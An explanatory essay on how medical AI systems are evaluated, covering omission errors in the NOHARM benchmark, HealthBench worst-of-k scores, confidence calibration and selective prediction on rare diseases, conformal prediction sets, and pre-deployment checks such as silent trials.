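A multiple-choice test can only show what happens when a model picks a bad answer, but a doctor may do more harm by forgetting something. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error, using 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across all the cases, and three physicians rated each one from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

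In the 2026 version of the study, 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources wrote free-text plans. Other language models then compared the plans with the ratings. The best system's plans could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst system's in 24.6%. The clinical tools did best. Doing nothing is a useful baseline, like the policy of clearing everyone. It would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system's plans did.

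More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A test that checks only for dangerous statements would miss most of them, and it can even favour responses that leave out needed advice. The score in *Beyond Accuracy* rises with the amount of risky language in a response, including urgent advice, whether or not the advice is correct. A chatbot that told the patient with failing breathing to go to the emergency room immediately could therefore score as riskier than one that didn't mention going. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses the most severe risk in a response as its overall score. This prevents harmless sentences from offsetting a lethal one, but it can also penalise correct advice that would be dangerous to follow without supervision.

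Some of the omissions counted in NOHARM may not be real failures. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The researchers say their rates describe this set of cases and are not rates of harm in real clinics. Most of the cases were low-urgency outpatient problems.

The full benchmark has 1,100 items because each case also appears in ten variants with irrelevant details changed. Results within a case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, so by the design-effect formula the 1,100 items provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. In a sample of that size, the best system's 2.9% is equivalent to about three to five severe errors. Wu and colleagues account for the correlation in their confidence intervals and found no significant differences among the four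 clinical tools.

The benchmark's overall score weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Under a ratio of 24, system B would easily beat A. But the team chose these weights because nearby ones gave almost the same ranking of models, not because a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. That stability is useful because modest disagreement about the weights won't change the ranking much, but it isn't evidence that the weights are right. The share of cases with a severe error is the better figure to quote because it doesn't depend on weights.

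Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their scores, but physicians often left out the model's good suggestions. Adding every suggestion to their plans would have produced better scores than either the physicians or the model achieved. A second reader can fix omissions with little effort, so checking plans for them seems a promising use of AI, even for doctors who don't trust its diagnoses.

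### The worst of several answers

A language model may answer the same question well nine times and dangerously the tenth. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes a score for this. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, a conversation's score is the total for the criteria that the response meets, divided by the most it could earn:

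$$\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the points for criterion $j$ and $z_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their company's own product. A doctor asked about a haemophilia patient who was bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure kept falling. The response earned 7 points for recommending fluids but lost 10 for never saying to call for emergency help, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25. Advising the doctor to call for help at the start would have raised the score to 17. That 20-point difference is large for one conversation, but across 5,000 conversations it changes the average score by only 0.00016, on a scale where full marks are 1.

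The criteria also limit which errors count. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) criticises HealthBench for penalising only the unsafe statements that clinicians listed in advance, when there are almost endless ways to give bad advice.

The worst-of-$k$ score asks how good the worst of $k$ answers to the same question is likely to be. With $n$ answers sorted from worst to best, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, it is

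$$\text{worst-of-}k = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, s_{(i)}.$$

The fraction is the chance that answer $i$ is the worst in a random draw of $k$. The benchmark then averages the result over all questions. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance. OpenAI's o3, the best model when HealthBench was released, averaged 0.60, so a one-third drop would put its worst-case score at about 0.40.

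Wang, Tang and colleagues used the same measure on 60 of their questions, with ten answers to each. By $k = 10$, the score of MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, had fallen by about a third. DeepSeek-R1 fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds of their scores. MedGPT's developer led the study, so there is reason for some caution about its first place. The drop in every model's score is more believable, though all the models date from 2025.

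Worst-of-$k$ measures inconsistency, which is different from failure on rare cases. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and another is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Both average 90%, but the worst of ten answers is correct on 35% of questions ($0.9^{10}$) for the first model and 90% for the second. If the questions the second model gets wrong were all emergencies, its high worst-of-ten score would not show that. The measure can also overstate how often a model fails, because a grader that wrongly fails 2% of good answers would fail at least one of ten good answers 18% of the time.

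Developers could deal with both problems by reporting worst-of-$k$ separately for emergencies and having physicians check the lowest-scoring answers, but recent announcements still rely mostly on averages. HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' questions, deliberately includes 3.5 times as many of the hardest conversations. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports an overall score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 43.7 for physicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other physicians, but it gives no worst-of-$k$ figure. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the mean of three runs on each HealthBench question, although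 it could have included the worst of the three without further testing.

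## Whether a model's confidence warns of errors on rare cases

A hospital could tolerate a system that fails on rare diseases if its confidence dropped on the cases it got wrong, because a doctor could then take over those cases. The results so far are mixed. In the Boston Children's study, mean confidence was about twice as high on consistently correct answers as on incorrect or unknown ones. But the psychiatric chatbots rated their confidence as high on all 23 emergencies they missed. On the radiology test RadSaFE-200, mean confidence was almost as high on high-risk errors (87.8) as on correct answers (94.9).

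### Calibrated on average, overconfident on a subgroup

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $q$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q.$$

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

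$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total.

Like accuracy, ECE weights every case equally, so a small group barely affects it. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on each of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are infants. It is correct for 30 of the infants and 8,970 of the other 9,900 patients, or 9,000 in all. Its ECE is zero because underconfidence of 0.6 percentage points on the other patients cancels overconfidence of 60 points on the infants. A hospital that measured calibration separately for infants would see the problem and could lower the reported confidence for them.

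Rare diseases are harder because nobody knows beforehand which patients have one. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition. If nothing in their records distinguishes those 100 from the rest, a system that answers "harmless, 99% confident" every time is perfectly calibrated, yet it is wrong with 99% confidence on every dangerous case. Recalibration can't help, because 99% is the right figure given the records. (A doctor can still act on the remaining 1% if the condition is bad enough to justify a test.) So when a study finds a model overconfident on patients who turned out to have a rare disease, even an ideal model would show some of that overconfidence.

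Confidence can also be useful without being calibrated. To decide which cases a doctor should review first, a hospital only needs wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. The AUC measures this too, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that reports 99% on its right answers and 98% on its wrong ones has an AUC of 1 but is badly calibrated. The system that reported 90% for everyone had an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, so its confidence was no help in choosing which cases to review.

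Reducing a model's calibration error (ECE) does not necessarily make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC). *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used scripted prompts to challenge small image-reading models on their answers to medical questions, then had a second model read the exchange and revise the confidence. For one medical model, this cut the ECE from 44 points to 26, but the AUC rose only from 0.49 to 0.55. Across the four models tested, the AUC after revision was between 0.55 and 0.59, so the revised confidence would still give a doctor little idea of which answers to check.

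### Where the confidence comes from

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, compared several confidence signals on rare diseases, using 2,000 patients from Phenopacket Store, the collection behind the benchmark of 5,213 published cases. Each language model received a patient's coded features and returned five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. The researchers analysed the 939 patients with an ultra-rare disease (affecting fewer than 1 person in 100,000) separately.

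The simplest signal is the confidence a model states when asked. The model generates this number as text, and it need not match the model's success rate. In the cases where Jiang and colleagues examined this, stated confidence took only 5 to 14 distinct values. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, gave its highest value to its answers for 140 ultra-rare patients, so no threshold could pick out its most confident 90. It was right for about 16% of those 140, compared with 4.3% of ultra-rare patients overall, but a doctor who relied on those answers would still have been misled about five times out of six.

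Developers can also read off the probability a model gave to the words of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, with raw score $\ell_k$ for option $k$, the probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

These probabilities have to add up to one. If a model assigns almost no probability to a disease it never learned, nearly all of it goes to familiar diseases, and one of them can look very likely. For the same Qwen model, the AUC of this signal was 0.79 on less rare diseases but 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where right answers tended to have lower probabilities than wrong ones. A hospital that kept only the high-probability answers would have discarded many of the few right ones. The ultra-rare estimate is based on only about 40 right answers, although its 95% interval lies entirely below 0.5. The signal isn't available for some commercial models.

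Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers match. This detects uncertainty, but a model that has never learned the right disease can give the same wrong name every time. Jiang and colleagues drew ten answers for each of 600 patients from a small model that was right 17.3% of the time. In 87.7% of cases, the two answers with the highest probabilities were identical, so most of the matching pairs must have been wrong.

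Agreement between different kinds of system is more informative. The researchers also built a retriever, a program that ranks diseases by how well their recorded features match the patient's. A small language model's first answer was much more likely to be right when it agreed with the retriever's ranking. On ultra-rare diseases, this agreement predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.92 for four small models and about 0.76 for two larger DeepSeek models.

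A system can also measure how far a new patient is from the cases it was trained on, for example with

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert,$$

where $\phi$ turns a case into a list of features and $x_i$ are the training cases. A large distance suggests that the case is unfamiliar. The trouble is that a rare disease often looks like a common one. A patient with giant cell myocarditis may sit close to hundreds of ordinary heart patients, and a network that never learned to separate the two diseases may have no feature that would show the difference. The subtle changes in X-ray machines that slip past automatic checks are a similar problem.

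### The ceiling on selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and if correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, it also raises accuracy on the cases the system still answers.

However well the ranking works, it can only choose among answers the model has already given. Suppose a model is right on a share $p$ of $N$ cases and answers a share $c$ of them. It answers $cN$ cases, and at most $pN$ of those can be right, because there are no other right answers to choose. Its accuracy on the answered cases is therefore at most

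$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right).$$

If a model would be right on only 50 of 1,000 patients and it answers the 100 it is most confident about, it can't be right on more than half of those 100. To reach 90% accuracy, it would have to answer fewer than 60 patients, and its confidence would have to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

Jiang and colleagues use this as a first check before working on calibration. The table shows how often each kind of system ranked the right disease first, and the highest accuracy it could reach if it answered for only a tenth of the patients with ultra-rare diseases.

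| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases | Ceiling at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% | 36–76% |
| DeepSeek-V4, three configurations | 41–50% | 15.8–22.4% | 100% |
| Exomiser, features only | 21.2% | 13.3% | 100% |
| The researchers' retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

None of the eight small models could reach 50% accuracy at this coverage, whatever confidence signal a hospital used, but two of the five medical models could in principle. If a doctor is willing to read a model's first five suggestions, and the answer counts as correct when any of them is right, the ceiling rules out only four of the eight small models.

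The fall from around 40% to under 5% is exaggerated because one well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, supplied 35% of the less rare cases. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases is about 10%, and accuracy falls by a factor of two to six. The low figures for ultra-rare diseases, which determine the ceiling, hardly change.

Stated confidence was useful for DeepSeek-V4, a large model from 2026. On patients with ultra-rare conditions, the most confident tenth of its answers was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with 16% to 22% for all answers. These figures are a best case, because the researchers counted correct answers first when confidence was tied. When they broke ties at random, only one of the three configurations still exceeded 50%.

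These results help explain why confidence has a mixed record. Confidence ratings can't help much if a model gets few answers right, as the small models did, or gives nearly every answer the same rating, as the psychiatric chatbots did. They are more useful to a hospital when the model is more accurate and spreads its ratings over many values. DeepSeek-V4 is more accurate, but its ratings are only partly spread out.

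### The gap between the first and second candidates

The most useful signal in the study came from the retriever, which scores each of the 8,553 diseases in its catalogue by the total information content of the features the patient and the disease share.

A high top score would seem to mean a confident answer, but it mostly reflects how much someone wrote down about the patient. A patient with 20 recorded features can share several with almost any disease, so every disease scores higher than it would for a patient with three. In symbols, the score of disease $d$ for patient $x$ is roughly

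$$s(d \mid x) = b(x) + r(d \mid x),$$

where $b(x)$ is a level shared by all the diseases and $r(d \mid x)$ is specific to one. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes $b(x)$ and leaves the margin, which shows how clearly the leading disease beats its closest rival.

Accuracy was 45.8% for the tenth of ultra-rare patients with the highest top scores, and 81.0% for the tenth with the largest margins. Exomiser was also more accurate when the margin was large. It put the right gene first for 13.3% of all ultra-rare patients, and for 29.0% of the tenth with the largest margins. Its top score was useless for selecting patients because 228 patients had practically the same one.

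The 81% figure needs qualifying because a hospital can't pick out the ultra-rare patients in advance and would have to apply one threshold to everyone. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the retriever was right for 71% of the selected patients, with a 95% interval of 59% to 80%.

The patient records and the disease catalogue also overlap, since both draw heavily on the same publications and one curator's account created 98.7% of the records. The researchers got the 25.6% overall accuracy after removing any feature of the correct disease that only the patient's own case report supported. When they removed every feature the report supported, even if other sources supported it too, overall accuracy fell to 5.2% and accuracy on the selected tenth fell to 12.3%. This stricter rule probably removes too much, since some of those features are well established elsewhere. On 243 ultra-rare patients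 from three independent collections, the retriever was right 23% of the time, but the results ranged from 0% to 54% between collections. Selecting by margin multiplied accuracy by 2.4 to 3.3 under every version of the rule, so that multiplier is much better supported than any particular accuracy figure.

The researchers also built a hybrid that keeps the language model's first answer if the retriever ranks that disease in its top five, and otherwise gives the retriever's first answer. With the margin as the confidence signal, four hybrids built on small models were correct for about 74% to 81% of the selected ultra-rare patients. But this accuracy came from the retriever. Across all ultra-rare patients, each hybrid was slightly less accurate than the retriever alone.

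Confidence signals barely helped in choosing between DeepSeek-V4's answer and the retriever's for ultra-rare patients. The retriever alone was right for about 25% of these patients, and always choosing correctly between the two would have raised that to 39.2%. The researchers trained a classifier to make the choice from all the available confidence signals, but it gained only about 0.2 points.

The margin has another weakness, which matters for newly described diseases. It removes the level that the candidates' scores share, and with it information about whether any candidate fits the patient well. The rare-disease data can't test this because the right disease is always in the catalogue. In a test on scientific abstracts, the researchers deleted some documents so that certain queries had no right answer. The margin was the worst of three signals for identifying those queries, although it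 had been better than the top score for judging whether the first result was right. A hospital would need one signal for whether to trust the first disease on a list and another for whether the right disease is likely to be on the list.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that a hospital would also need about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases to certify 80% accuracy on the selected tenth, partly because the measured accuracy, 81%, is so close to the target. Few hospitals are likely to have that many. The certificate would also not transfer well to new diseases. On diseases absent from the calibration data, the procedure exceeded its promised error rate in as many as 44% of trials, when it should have done so in at most 10%.

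### When information is missing or no offered answer is right

Real patients often arrive with an incomplete history, and a model that has never learned a disease is like someone taking a multiple-choice test with the right option missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with changes meant to imitate both situations.

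On the original questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with 82.8% of its answers right and an average reported confidence of 80.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right 49.8% of the time but averaged 98.7% confidence.

The researchers then added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. The criticism is weak because the warnings removed no information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed either. A well-calibrated model's confidence should therefore have stayed about the same.

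The second change is more revealing. The researchers deleted the correct option and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
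| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

All five models chose a wrong answer most of the time. The replacement option, "insufficient information", partly explains this. Nothing was missing from the question, so a model that had worked out the right answer might reasonably have rejected that option and picked the closest alternative. "None of these" would have been fairer.

GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than GPT-4o but was much less confident in them. Its average confidence fell by about 12 points when the right answer was removed, and roughly three quarters of its wrong answers had a confidence of 80% or less. A clinic that reviewed every answer with a confidence of 80% or less would have caught most of GPT-5's errors and very few of LLaMA's. It would probably have had to review many correct answers too, since GPT-5's average confidence on ordinary questions was only 81%.

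LLaMA's token probabilities warned of errors despite its high stated confidence. The option it chose had an average probability of 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while its stated confidence was 97%. For GPT-4o, the two measures were nearly equal, at 88% and 86%, so checking the token probabilities would not have helped.

Jiang and colleagues imitated an incomplete history more closely by deleting 30% of each patient's features, starting with the most distinctive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. Even under a more lenient scoring rule, only about 22% of its most confident tenth of answers were right, and 13% when half the features were missing. The retriever did better, with 62% and 40% of its selected tenth correct. The test is deliberately harsh, but a first appointment often lacks the most distinctive findings.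 A confidence threshold that works on complete records could therefore be unsafe for the patients with whom doctors most need help.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the exam questions were not specifically about rare diseases. Results from DeepSeek-V4, the newest model in these experiments, show that a recent model's confidence can be useful for predicting errors on rare diseases but can lose most of that usefulness when the clues are missing.

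### Which patients the system declines to answer

Selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident, can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some patients. Suppose a network looks for fluid around the lungs and has learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors use to treat it. Of 100 patients who have fluid but no tube, the network is confident about 40 and correct on 5 of them. It is unsure about the other 60 and correct on 50 of them. Its accuracy on this group is 55% if it answers for everyone, but 12.5% if it answers only when confident. The overall average can still rise because most other patients follow the pattern the network has learned.

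In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found such effects in five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. In a test of hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy on the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy, fell as the model answered fewer cases. On the X-rays, accuracy on the worst group, patients with fluid but no tube or other device, rose and fell. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the model answered half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst.

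The explanation lies in how confidence is spread over right and wrong answers. Give each case a number $M$ equal to the model's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold $t$, accuracy on the answered cases is

$$\frac{P(M \ge t)}{P(M \ge t) + P(M \le -t)}.$$

If $M$ follows a bell curve centred above zero, the model is right more than half the time, and a higher threshold removes wrong answers faster than right ones. If the curve is centred below zero, the reverse happens. Jones and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Real data don't always fit the pattern. Qwen was usually wrong on ultra-rare diseases, but its most confident answers on them were still better than its average. Even so, the formula is a reason to check each group before assuming that a higher threshold improves accuracy for all of them.

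Selective prediction worked much better for models trained with group DRO, which concentrates on the group the model handles worst. Their accuracy rose for every group as they answered fewer cases. Group DRO requires group labels during training, so it doesn't help with a subgroup nobody has identified.

Choosing a different confidence score can also help, but the best choice varies. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images to text descriptions, with thresholds set so that they answered about 80% of images. On Waterbirds, selecting by margin left the least-answered group 13 to 22 points below average coverage. Selecting by the top score cut this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On another dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same switch raised the error rate in the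 worst setting by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it didn't narrow the coverage gap.

The margin was therefore the less fair score for Waterbirds but a much more accurate one for rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the scores alone which will work better, so a hospital has to test both on patients whose diagnoses it knows.

The rare-disease margin also had a fairness problem. It selected none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded features as confident cases, compared with 24.6% of patients with more than 15. The system could have helped some of these 217 patients, since the retriever was right about 19.4% of them, not much worse than the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven features. But the margin grows with the number of features, so they could never qualify. This would most affect people at a first appointment or in a clinic that doesn't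 code features in detail. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the general result as a two-track process, in which some people get AI assistance with their cases and others, often from under-represented groups, do not.

Passing a case to a doctor can also affect how the doctor treats it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had 259 clinicians decide how to treat written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI system tended to get wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were right without AI, compared with 50% when clinicians saw its wrong predictions. Showing a message that the model "defers to you" instead of those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without AI.

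The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, so the system abstained with unrealistic accuracy. The clinicians may still have taken a withheld prediction as reassurance. For a rare disease that would be dangerous, because the cases where a system abstains are the ones where a doctor most needs to keep looking.

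### Prediction sets and rare classes

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers, rather than one answer with a confidence, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

The method needs a set of calibration cases with known answers. For each case, it calculates how poorly the right answer fitted, for instance as one minus the probability the model gave it. With $n$ calibration cases and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, it sorts these scores and sets the threshold at the one in position

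$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. For a new patient, the list includes every disease whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of the right disease is equally likely to land in any position among the $n+1$, so the list contains the right disease at least 95% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.05.

Coverage is the share of cases whose right answer is on the list. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* that overall coverage weights each class by how common it is, just as aggregate accuracy does. If a disease makes up 1% of patients, a system could cover none of them and 96% of the other patients, and its overall coverage would still be $0.99 \times 0.96$, or just over 95%.

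Something similar happened in practice when the researchers used photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare in the data. Lists with 90% overall coverage averaged only 1.57 species, but for 421 species they contained the right answer no more than half the time. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in predictions about the course of Alzheimer's disease, where coverage for patients at high clinical risk was 6.1 points below the promised level. Coverage for groups defined by sex, age, education and race was on target on average, so a check limited to those groups would have missed the problem.

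One fix is to set a separate threshold for each disease, which guarantees 95% coverage for each. But the threshold has to be one of the $n$ scores from patients with that disease, so $0.95(n+1)$ can't exceed $n$, and $n$ must be at least 19. With 18 patients or fewer, the disease has to go on every list to guarantee 95% coverage. Finding 19 cases of a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000 would take about 38,000 ordinary patients.

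Even with 19 cases, the threshold is unreliable. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 19 patients a hospital might have drawn. The chance that a particular set gives a true coverage below $x$ is $x^{19}$, so about one hospital in ten would end up with coverage below 89%. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that thresholds from so few cases are noisy and often make the lists far too long. On the plant data, separate thresholds raised the average list length from 1.57 to 780 species.

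Ding and colleagues offer two compromises. One divides the model's probability for each class by how common the class is, the same correction as full logit adjustment. With this correction, the average list had 2.57 species, and the number of species with coverage of 50% or less fell from 421 to 180. The other takes a weighted average of the shared threshold and each class's separate threshold. With 99% of the weight on the separate thresholds, the average list had 7.6 species, compared with 780 when they had all the weight. Both methods guarantee overall coverage, though the guarantee is weaker for the weighted average, and neither guarantees coverage for a particular rare class.

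The researchers also gave extra weight to 33 species at risk of extinction. This raised coverage for those species, made the lists slightly longer and had no visible effect on the other species. A hospital could do the same for the diseases that are most harmful to miss, so that the method accounts for severity as well as rarity.

For classes with no calibration cases, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, estimate a threshold from the model's own parameters. Classes that the model represents as similar to many others are easy to confuse, so they need a looser threshold. On 300 kinds of everyday image with no calibration cases, the method raised coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0) without lengthening the average list. It made no difference on a large collection of plant and animal species.

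Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, a test could not detect an improvement in the worst class, even for a method that had seen the right answers. Most rare diseases in the studies above have far fewer cases, so a test on them could not show whether a correction works.

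## What to require before and after deployment

If a hospital rejects an AI system because testing exposed a weakness, patients continue to get their current care, which may be no safer. The hospital should compare four options on the same patients: the system alone, the clinician alone, the two together, and the system for some cases with clinicians for the rest.

The GEMINI study did this for breast screening, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compares several arrangements with this routine double reading:

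| Arrangement | Reading workload | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an additional reader | +6% | +11.3% | more |
| AI as second reader for some cases | −44% | −5.8% | one fewer |
| AI as second reader for negative cases only | −37% | −12.2% | the same |

The first row comes from live use and the other two from modelling. A difference of one cancer could be chance, and it would barely change an average over all the women screened. A hospital therefore has to compare the options separately on the dangerous cases.

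The result also depends on the threshold. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a study by Milch and colleagues in which radiologists found 88.6% of cancers on digital mammograms and recalled 7.2% of women. An AI system found 74.4% of cancers with a recall rate of 14.0% when only its "elevated risk" cases counted as positive. When intermediate-risk cases also counted, it found 94.0% with a recall rate of 41.8%. Neither threshold makes the AI a good replacement for radiologists. It might still safely clear the 58% of women below the lower threshold, if a hospital accepted missing about 6% of cancers.

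"The clinician alone" can also mean very different things depending on the clinician. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* tested an algorithm on a rare emergency, prolonged seizures visible in recordings of brain activity. Seven experts read the recordings, and their majority view served as the correct answer. The algorithm caught seven of only eight cases, while the experts' sensitivity ranged from 12.5% (one case) to 100%. The algorithm would greatly help the least sensitive reader but be of little use to the most sensitive, who caught every case but raised more false alarms than the algorithm.

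A clinician using an AI system doesn't reliably do better than the better of the two working alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which physician-AI teams did no better than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

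Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, offer an explanation. In their experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent evidence, even though both may rest on the same shadow in the image.

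### Where no specialist is available

Suppose specialists catch 90% of cases of a dangerous disease, a system catches 75%, and a general doctor working alone catches 50%. Replacing the specialists with the system would mean 15 more missed cases in every 100. In a clinic with no specialists, following the system's advice could mean 25 fewer. The same system can therefore be unacceptable as a replacement for specialists but valuable in a clinic without them, provided the clinic can test and treat the patients it flags. False alarms also do more harm where specialists are scarce.

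Some evidence supports this kind of use. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) summarises a trial by Korom and colleagues covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a GPT-4o-based safety net made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The trial detected no case in which the AI's advice caused harm, but short-term patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups. Normand and colleagues point out that such studies mainly report aggregated error rates, which can hide an increase in a rare, severe kind of error.

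*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports a 27.5-percentage-point improvement in diagnostic accuracy, far more than in the American trial. LUMS, the university that led the study, notes that Pakistan has a shortage of specialists and high patient loads. These conditions may partly explain the larger gain, and the training may have helped too.

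### Requirements before launch

A hospital can start by naming the conditions it must not miss and setting a minimum sensitivity for each. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* set its AI's threshold in advance for a target sensitivity of 99% and also tested a stricter target of 99.5%. Its main analysis left out cases with discordant readings, which are likely to be the hard ones, but the researchers also calculated best-case and worst-case results with them included. A hospital should ask for the worst-case result. If a condition is too rare to test, the system's sensitivity for it is unknown, and the hospital should keep its existing route for patients a doctor suspects of having it.

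Excluding some uses limits the system to cases like those it can handle. This works only if someone can recognise an excluded case before the system processes it. A hospital can screen out X-rays that show a metal implant, but it can exclude patients with an undiagnosed rare disease only indirectly, for instance by not using the system for young adults with sudden heart failure. Exclusion also harms the excluded patients if they then get worse care than everyone else.

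A hospital that plans to refer uncertain cases to a clinician should check that the system is less confident when it makes errors in the must-not-miss conditions, and that the hospital has enough staff to handle the referrals.

In a silent trial, the system runs on real patients as they arrive, and the hospital records its outputs without acting on them. This tests the system on local equipment and the local mix of patients without exposing anyone to its mistakes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. It also found that researchers described and justified them in widely varying ways, and that there were no formal guidelines. Lana Tikhomirov, the corresponding author, calls the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

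A silent trial still needs a correct answer for each patient. *The silent trial* describes such a trial for a system that predicts from ultrasound whether a swollen kidney is obstructed. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. A system could therefore score well by predicting what surgeons do, including their mistakes.

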